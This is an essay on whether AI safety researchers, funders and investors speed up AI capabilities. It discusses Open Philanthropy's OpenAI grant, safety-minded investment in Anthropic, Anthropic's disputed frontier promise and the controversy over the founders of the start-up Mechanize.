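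Kidd's own case shows that people's work can reveal little about their views. He called the race between the companies "very reckless" and wanted governments to help slow it down. Yet he runs a programme whose graduates often join those companies, and a respondent at the Summit on Existential Security compared most such fellowships to internships for the labs. Kidd believes that market forces make AGI very hard to stop. He also believes that "all safety work is capabilities work", so he sees no way to do useful safety research without advancing capabilities to some degree.

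Safety jobs outside the frontier companies are also scarce. In 2024, 36 people stayed on for an extension of the MATS programme. MATS reported that by that December, 33% of them were doing independent research, 17% had not found work and only 6%, or two people, were at technical safety organisations. Barnes points out that many safety organisations can't take on more people because they lack the managers to supervise them. If someone's only offer is from a frontier company, accepting it is very little evidence of their views on speeding up AI capabilities.

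Suppose that 60% of researchers who oppose speeding up AI would accept a safety job at a frontier company, as would 80% of those who don't oppose it. If a researcher is equally likely to be in either group, learning that she accepted lowers the chance that she is an opponent only from 50% to 43%, while learning that she refused raises it to 67%. Refusals are thus more informative than acceptances, but we rarely hear about them.

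Even a real safety job can speed up AI by freeing other people to build it. Suppose a company needs ten people to test its models before customers will buy them. If it can't hire ten safety researchers, it has to move ten of its engineers from capabilities work to testing. Safety researchers who take those jobs let the engineers keep building the next model, which speeds up AI about as much as if the researchers had joined the capabilities team themselves. But if the company would otherwise have skipped the tests, the researchers make its models safer without freeing any engineers. To know which effect her job has, a safety researcher would need to know what her employer would have done without her.

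## Who gets funded, and what happens when grantees speed AI up

A funder of a frontier company faces the same uncertainty as a safety researcher who joins one, but can do more harm because one large grant can pay for dozens of employees. Even the anonymous expert who thought one extra researcher hardly changes the date of AGI made an exception for funders.

### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

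In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $30 million over three years to OpenAI, then a non-profit. Open Philanthropy's *OpenAI — General Support* (2017) explains that the funder valued the partnership that came with the grant more than what the money would buy. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and shared responsibility for overseeing safety and governance. Open Philanthropy received no shares.

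Open Philanthropy knew that most of OpenAI's work at the time was on advancing the state of the art, and this was part of the grant's appeal. It wanted to get close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI, was pushing research forward and employed top researchers, and it thought OpenAI and DeepMind fitted this description best. If powerful AI arrived within 20 years, it expected OpenAI to have far more influence than groups that worked only on reducing risk. It did not list faster AI progress among the grant's possible downsides.

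Open Philanthropy gave the Machine Intelligence Research Institute an eighth as much as OpenAI that October, $3.75 million over three years, according to its *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017). According to Hoffman's *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (2017), the OpenAI grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Hoffman suspected that OpenAI wanted a leading safety funder's endorsement more than its money. If so, the grant may have helped frontier research more by making it respectable among safety researchers than by paying for it.

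It is hard to say how much the grant sped AI up. One participant in the forum discussion *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat* rejected the idea that OpenAI might not have existed without the grant, and recalled that Sam Altman had been happy to have Open Philanthropy join but not desperate for its money. OpenAI was already more than a year old and had other donors. But a grant can speed up an organisation that would exist anyway, and about a year after this one, OpenAI was looking for more funders so that it could spend more on staff and computing power.

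The same participant thought Karnofsky had encouraged OpenAI's leaders to spend time on safety and governance, but that it was hard to tell what difference this made. That is awkward for Open Philanthropy, which had justified the grant mainly by the influence it expected to gain.

Open Philanthropy also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with her brother Dario and Paul Christiano, both OpenAI researchers who advised Open Philanthropy. People this close are unlikely to shun one another for working on capabilities. Karnofsky has since said that faster AI progress is bad, all else equal. Like Ajeya Cotra, he seems to treat it as a drawback that benefits can outweigh.

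### Safety funders who invested in Anthropic

Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021 in a round led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a major funder of AI safety work. Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder who funds most of Open Philanthropy's grants, also invested. Sam Bankman-Fried, whose foundation was also funding AI safety work, led a $580 million round in April 2022, seven months before his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed.

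Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, investing in AI and spending the proceeds on AI safety. He argues that prominent founders have no trouble raising money, and that without him Anthropic would probably have relied on venture capital from the start. But he concedes that his critics have a point if people should choose as though they were choosing for everyone who reasons as they do. Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in debates about AI risk, reasoned differently and turned down a chance to invest in Anthropic.

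An invented example shows why the two perspectives differ. Suppose ten safety-minded investors each offer a frontier company $10 million, and if any one withdrew, a venture capital firm would be 90% likely to replace them. Each can say they add only $1 million on average to AI development, which comes to $10 million across all ten. But if all ten withdrew together, venture capital might replace only half the money, in which case the group adds $50 million.

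Even so, if the shares rose fiftyfold, the group would have $5 billion to spend on safety. The group would regret its choice only if a dollar of investment did 100 times as much harm as a dollar of safety research does good. But this calculation leaves out some of the harm. Well-known safety funders give a company credibility as well as money, and they may find it harder to criticise a company they partly own.

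The proceeds also have to reach safety research. FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its Anthropic shares to repay creditors, and Fortune reported in November 2026 that one of the buyers, the trading firm Jane Street, stood to gain $35 billion.

### Where the money for safety comes from now

By early 2026 Anthropic's founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company was arranging for employees to sell about $6 billion of shares. Many people expected much of this money to go to AI safety, partly through Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy).

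There is no reliable total for how much of the field's funding comes from frontier companies' shares, but a small fraction of Anthropic's wealth would be enough to dominate it. If employees gave AI safety a tenth of the $6 billion from one share sale, they would donate $600 million. At $250,000 per person per year, the roughly 1,100 people who worked in the field in 2025 cost about $275 million a year, so the donations could pay for all of them for more than two years.

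A writer on the Effective Altruism Forum asked what happens when an AI company's staff become the main funders of the organisations meant to oversee it. Even if no donor makes a threat, the director of a small non-profit might decide not to publish a report attacking Anthropic's latest release that year.

Investment returns also change who funds the field. Suppose two donors start with $10 million each. One refuses on principle to invest in frontier companies and doubles her money elsewhere. The other invests in one and makes 50 times his money, a return that Anthropic's earliest investors have probably exceeded. He now has $500 million to her $20 million, or 96% of their combined funds. Even if half of all donors followed a norm against investing in frontier companies, the other half would soon hold most of the money.

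### Screening grants for spillover

At least two funding programmes have tried to exclude work because it might advance capabilities. After Cotra's poll, Open Philanthropy excluded projects to build more capable AI agents from the programme she had proposed. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation, in partnership with Open Philanthropy, invited proposals for research on safe machine learning but excluded any that would make systems safer mainly by making them better at standard tasks. Ren and colleagues later proposed a similar test for telling safety progress from general progress.

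Funders rarely explain rejections in public, so neither example shows how often they turn down a promising project because of spillover. Open Philanthropy's plans for following up its OpenAI grant are more revealing. It intended to ask whether OpenAI had become a positive force for reducing risk and whether it was still one of the leading AI groups. OpenAI would do better on the second question if it advanced AI faster than expected.

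Funders can guess from a research proposal how the results might be used, but they have a harder time predicting what the researchers will do with their skills and reputations after the grant ends.

### What Anthropic said about the frontier

Many safety researchers believed that Anthropic had promised not to push the frontier of AI capabilities. The evidence consists of published statements and people's memories of private conversations.

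| Date | What Anthropic is supposed to have said | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | It would build leading models for safety research but release only second-best ones | The writer Gwern Branwen's memory of talking to Dario Amodei |
| Before March 2024 | It would not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch | Dustin Moskovitz's memory of what Amodei told him |
| March 2023 | It did not want to advance the rate of capabilities progress | Published by Anthropic |
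| March 2024 | Claude 3 Opus outperformed its competitors on most common tests | Published by Anthropic |

Anthropic probably did give people this impression, because these accounts and the employee's remark about staying just short of the front agree well enough. The accounts aren't fully independent, since Branwen described his conversation after Moskovitz had spoken publicly about his own. Nobody has produced a written promise, and the published statement from 2023 sets no limit on what the company may release.

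Complaints became much louder after Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. Defenders replied that GPT-4 was by then a year old and the new model was only slightly better, so the launch had hardly moved the frontier. They also said that Anthropic had never made a public commitment, and that a company far behind its rivals would learn less about dangerous models and have less influence on regulation.

The first defence depended on the lead being small, and it has weakened as Anthropic has continued to release leading models. The second is correct about the public record but doesn't help much if Amodei told an investor something different. The third is an argument for changing the policy, and it would have been more reassuring if the company had announced and explained the change.

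One critic later wrote that Anthropic had given a "mealy-mouthed" promise to stay behind the frontier, worded so that it was not quite a lie, and had then gone back on it. The same critic accused the company of weakening SB 1047, a California bill to regulate frontier AI, and of lying about its connections to effective altruism. Anthropic did ask for changes to the bill, but later said the amended version's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Only the first complaint is about the pace of AI, and all three are partly about trustworthiness.

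Anthropic seems to have faced few consequences for any of this. Jan Leike and Joe Carlsmith both joined after the release of Claude 3 Opus, and the company does not need safety funders' money. Some people in the field had also argued beforehand against shaming AI companies. They thought it would do most harm to the companies that responded to shaming, which were the ones that took safety arguments seriously.

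### Mechanize

In April 2025 Matthew Barnett, Tamay Besiroglu and Ege Erdil announced a start-up called Mechanize. All three had worked at Epoch AI, a research group that measures and forecasts AI progress. Besiroglu had co-founded Epoch, and Open Philanthropy had helped fund it. Safety researchers rely heavily on Epoch's data.

Mechanize builds simulated workplaces for AI agents. An agent might have to add a feature to an unfamiliar program. Software then grades the result, and the agent's developer uses the grade as a reward in training. 凤凰网's *斥资超百亿元！谷歌被曝挖角AI编程团队，成立近一年* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a test in which agents have 24 hours to write a program that imitates a Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. Developers can use such tasks to measure a model or to improve it.

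The founders wanted to automate the whole economy as soon as possible, because they thought this would make people much richer. They also noted that the world's workers earn about $60 trillion a year, a market they called "absurdly large".

#### "You are a traitor"

Holly Elmore, the executive director of PauseAI US, called Besiroglu a traitor in reply to his announcement on X and said this was "the opposite of keeping the world safe from powerful AI". *A tech founder is getting skewered online* (Dyos, 2025) also quoted an X user who took the news as near-confirmation that Epoch's research had been feeding into frontier capabilities work. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute expressed "huge respect" for the founders' work at Epoch but was sad to see them do this, according to Arab Times' *AI expert starts new company to replace all human workers with AI*.

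On the Effective Altruism Forum, one user feared a repeat of Anthropic, with people connected to the movement starting a company that ends up increasing AI capabilities. An Anthropic employee answered that Anthropic and Mechanize were not very similar, because Anthropic's founders had set out to make AI go well and Mechanize's made hardly any claim to altruism. This is a common defence of Anthropic, but the founders' intentions are little evidence of the company's effects.

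Another user suggested that people who benefit from safety funding might have some obligation not to act alone when most informed people in the community think the action harmful. Bostrom and colleagues proposed roughly this rule for avoiding the unilateralist's curse. The user doubted that the obligation clearly applied here, since the founders had never pretended to be more sympathetic than they were.

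#### Did they misuse safety money?

The most serious accusation was that the founders had taken money meant for safety and used the results to speed AI up. One critic first wrote that the money came from people who wanted to slow AI down, but corrected this after another user objected, saying the funders wanted to use capability trends to understand how to make AI safer.

Barnett denied the accusation. He said that Mechanize had separate funding and did not plan to make meaningful use of benchmarks, data or tools from his previous jobs. He also said that, as far as he knew, the grant that paid him contained nothing about slowing AI. He thought it absurd that he should have to follow past funders' preferences forever.

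A reader pointed out that "meaningful use" could still allow some use. Barnett replied, correctly, that nobody had offered any evidence against him. None of the critics in the discussion identified a particular dataset or tool that Mechanize had taken. But the founders clearly did take with them what they had learned and the reputations they had built.

Another user thought the obligation could be real but temporary. He imagined a young lawyer who spends several years at an environmental charity, learns the trade at its expense and then leaves for a lucrative job with a timber company. Many people would call that lawyer a sellout, even if the charity had never asked for a promise. Governments sometimes restrict officials' next jobs for similar reasons, partly to avoid the appearance of corruption. But the user probably wouldn't have blamed Barnett, because he wasn't convinced that Epoch and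 Mechanize were opposed in the way the charity and the timber company were.

Another objection applied even if no funds had been misused. Forecasting groups predict better if they employ people who disagree about AI risk, and colleagues share more if they trust one another. If sceptics use what they learn to start AI companies, funders will become wary of hiring sceptics, and the forecasts will get worse. One defender saw the arrangement as a fair trade between people with partly different values, in which the funders had paid for research and received it.

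#### Had the founders ever agreed?

Many commenters replied that the founders had never held the community's beliefs and so had not betrayed them. Barnett had been arguing publicly against slowing AI for at least two and a half years. One user who listened to several podcasts by the founders concluded that they didn't accept the usual arguments for AI risk at all, and perhaps didn't much respect the people who make those arguments.

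Still, Epoch had raised money and advertised jobs on the Effective Altruism Forum, so readers could reasonably assume it shared some of their concerns. Several readers had thought it existed to reduce the risk of catastrophe, and at least one learned otherwise only after the announcement.

At about the same time, Epoch's director, Jaime Sevilla, who did not join Mechanize, said that on balance he supported faster AI development. He was not very worried about a violent AI takeover, but he worried about concentration of power and about people gradually losing influence to machines. He had helped start Epoch to learn more about AI risk, and had become more sceptical of the risk as he learned. He stressed that these were his personal views and that his staff disagreed with one another.

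His reasons annoyed some people as much as his conclusion. He wanted his friends and family to benefit from AI, and thought rapid growth coming in 10 years rather than 20 could make a big difference to his older relatives. He would not wait 100 years even if waiting reduced the chance of AI being bad for the world from 15% to 1%, though he did not think anyone faced this choice.

Whether that is reasonable depends on whose interests count. Nearly everyone alive today would be dead after 100 years, so for someone who cares only about them, waiting would mean giving up almost all the benefits of AI to avoid a 14-point risk. Someone who cares equally about every future generation would gladly wait, because a century is short compared with the time humanity might survive. Some critics accused Sevilla of favouring his family over strangers, but a defender thought he was favouring present people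 over future ones, a view many effective altruists share.

His statement also led one commenter to ask whether an organisation whose views had changed should return the money it hasn't spent, as a left-wing campaign might if it moved to the centre. In early 2023 Epoch had been raising funds to last until September 2025, long enough for an organisation's views to change. But its donors had paid mainly for data and forecasts, which it kept producing, so they would have had a weaker case for a refund than the campaign's donors.

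#### What it cost them

The founders faced unpleasant criticism but seem to have suffered little else. Barnett's main defence on the forum had a score of −1 at one point, and a reader who found it unpersuasive urged others to stop downvoting it so that people would see it. Others told him that they still considered him an effective altruist. When the founders later wrote an essay attacking Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's case for AI doom, forum users debated its contents as they would anyone else's.

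Commenters also criticized Elmore, who had tried hardest to punish them. One called her post "pretty unreasonable" and said he judged her for it, not Barnett. Several denied that she spoke for effective altruists. Another thought she had only said what many people were feeling.

Some safety-minded people supported Mechanize. The recruitment site Welcome to the Jungle lists Marcus Abramovitch, who took part in the forum discussions, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, among the company's investors.

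Several commenters thought Mechanize would probably fail and people were overreacting. Start-ups often announce wild ambitions, and one commenter cited Vicarious, an AI company that Open Philanthropy had considered a possible industry leader in 2017. In April 2026, however, Mechanize raised $9.1 million at a valuation of $500 million. That August, SiliconANGLE's *Google targets AI startup Mechanize's technology and talent in proposed $1.5B deal* (2026) reported that Google was negotiating to license Mechanize's technology and hire some of its staff, mainly to improve Google's coding models.

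新浪网's *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (2026) reports that Google had completed the Mechanize deal by September. Besiroglu had been at Google DeepMind since August and now works for the same company as many prominent safety researchers.

### Broken promises or faster AI?

The complaints about Anthropic and Mechanize mix up two objections: that someone betrayed the community's trust and that someone sped AI up. To separate them, one forum commenter suggested that if the complaint is about betrayed trust, it should apply equally to people who let their funders down by slowing AI.

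AI safety researchers seem to object to a broken promise, or to grant-funded skills being put to another use, only when the result speeds up AI. If three Epoch researchers had left to campaign for a pause, using skills they had learned on grants meant for neutral forecasting, some funders might have grumbled, but it is hard to picture anyone in AI safety calling them traitors. Few safety researchers would have complained if Anthropic had promised to release a leading model in 2024 and then withheld it.

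Speeding up AI doesn't seem to be enough on its own to provoke this much anger among safety researchers. Dyos names other start-ups that promise to replace human workers, including Mercor and Artisan, but they seem to have caused much less anger, presumably because nobody had thought of their founders as colleagues. Mechanize's critics also spent far more time on whether its founders owed something to Epoch's funders than on how many weeks the company might take off AI timelines, which should have been the main question if acceleration alone were the problem.

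This pattern fits a norm that applies only to members of a group, as most professional norms do. A doctor who breaks a patient's confidence faces censure that a gossiping neighbour does not. But doctors can lose their licence, and they broadly agree about who is a doctor. In the case of Mechanize, people disagreed about whether the founders belonged to the community, whether they had broken any rule and whether Elmore was right to say so.

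Funders could settle some of this in advance by asking grantees to agree not to start or join a capabilities company for a year or two after the money runs out. This would replace a vague expectation with a public, written promise. It would also put off researchers who doubt the case for AI risk, so a forecasting group that wanted to hear from people like Barnett would have to decide whether the protection was worth losing them.
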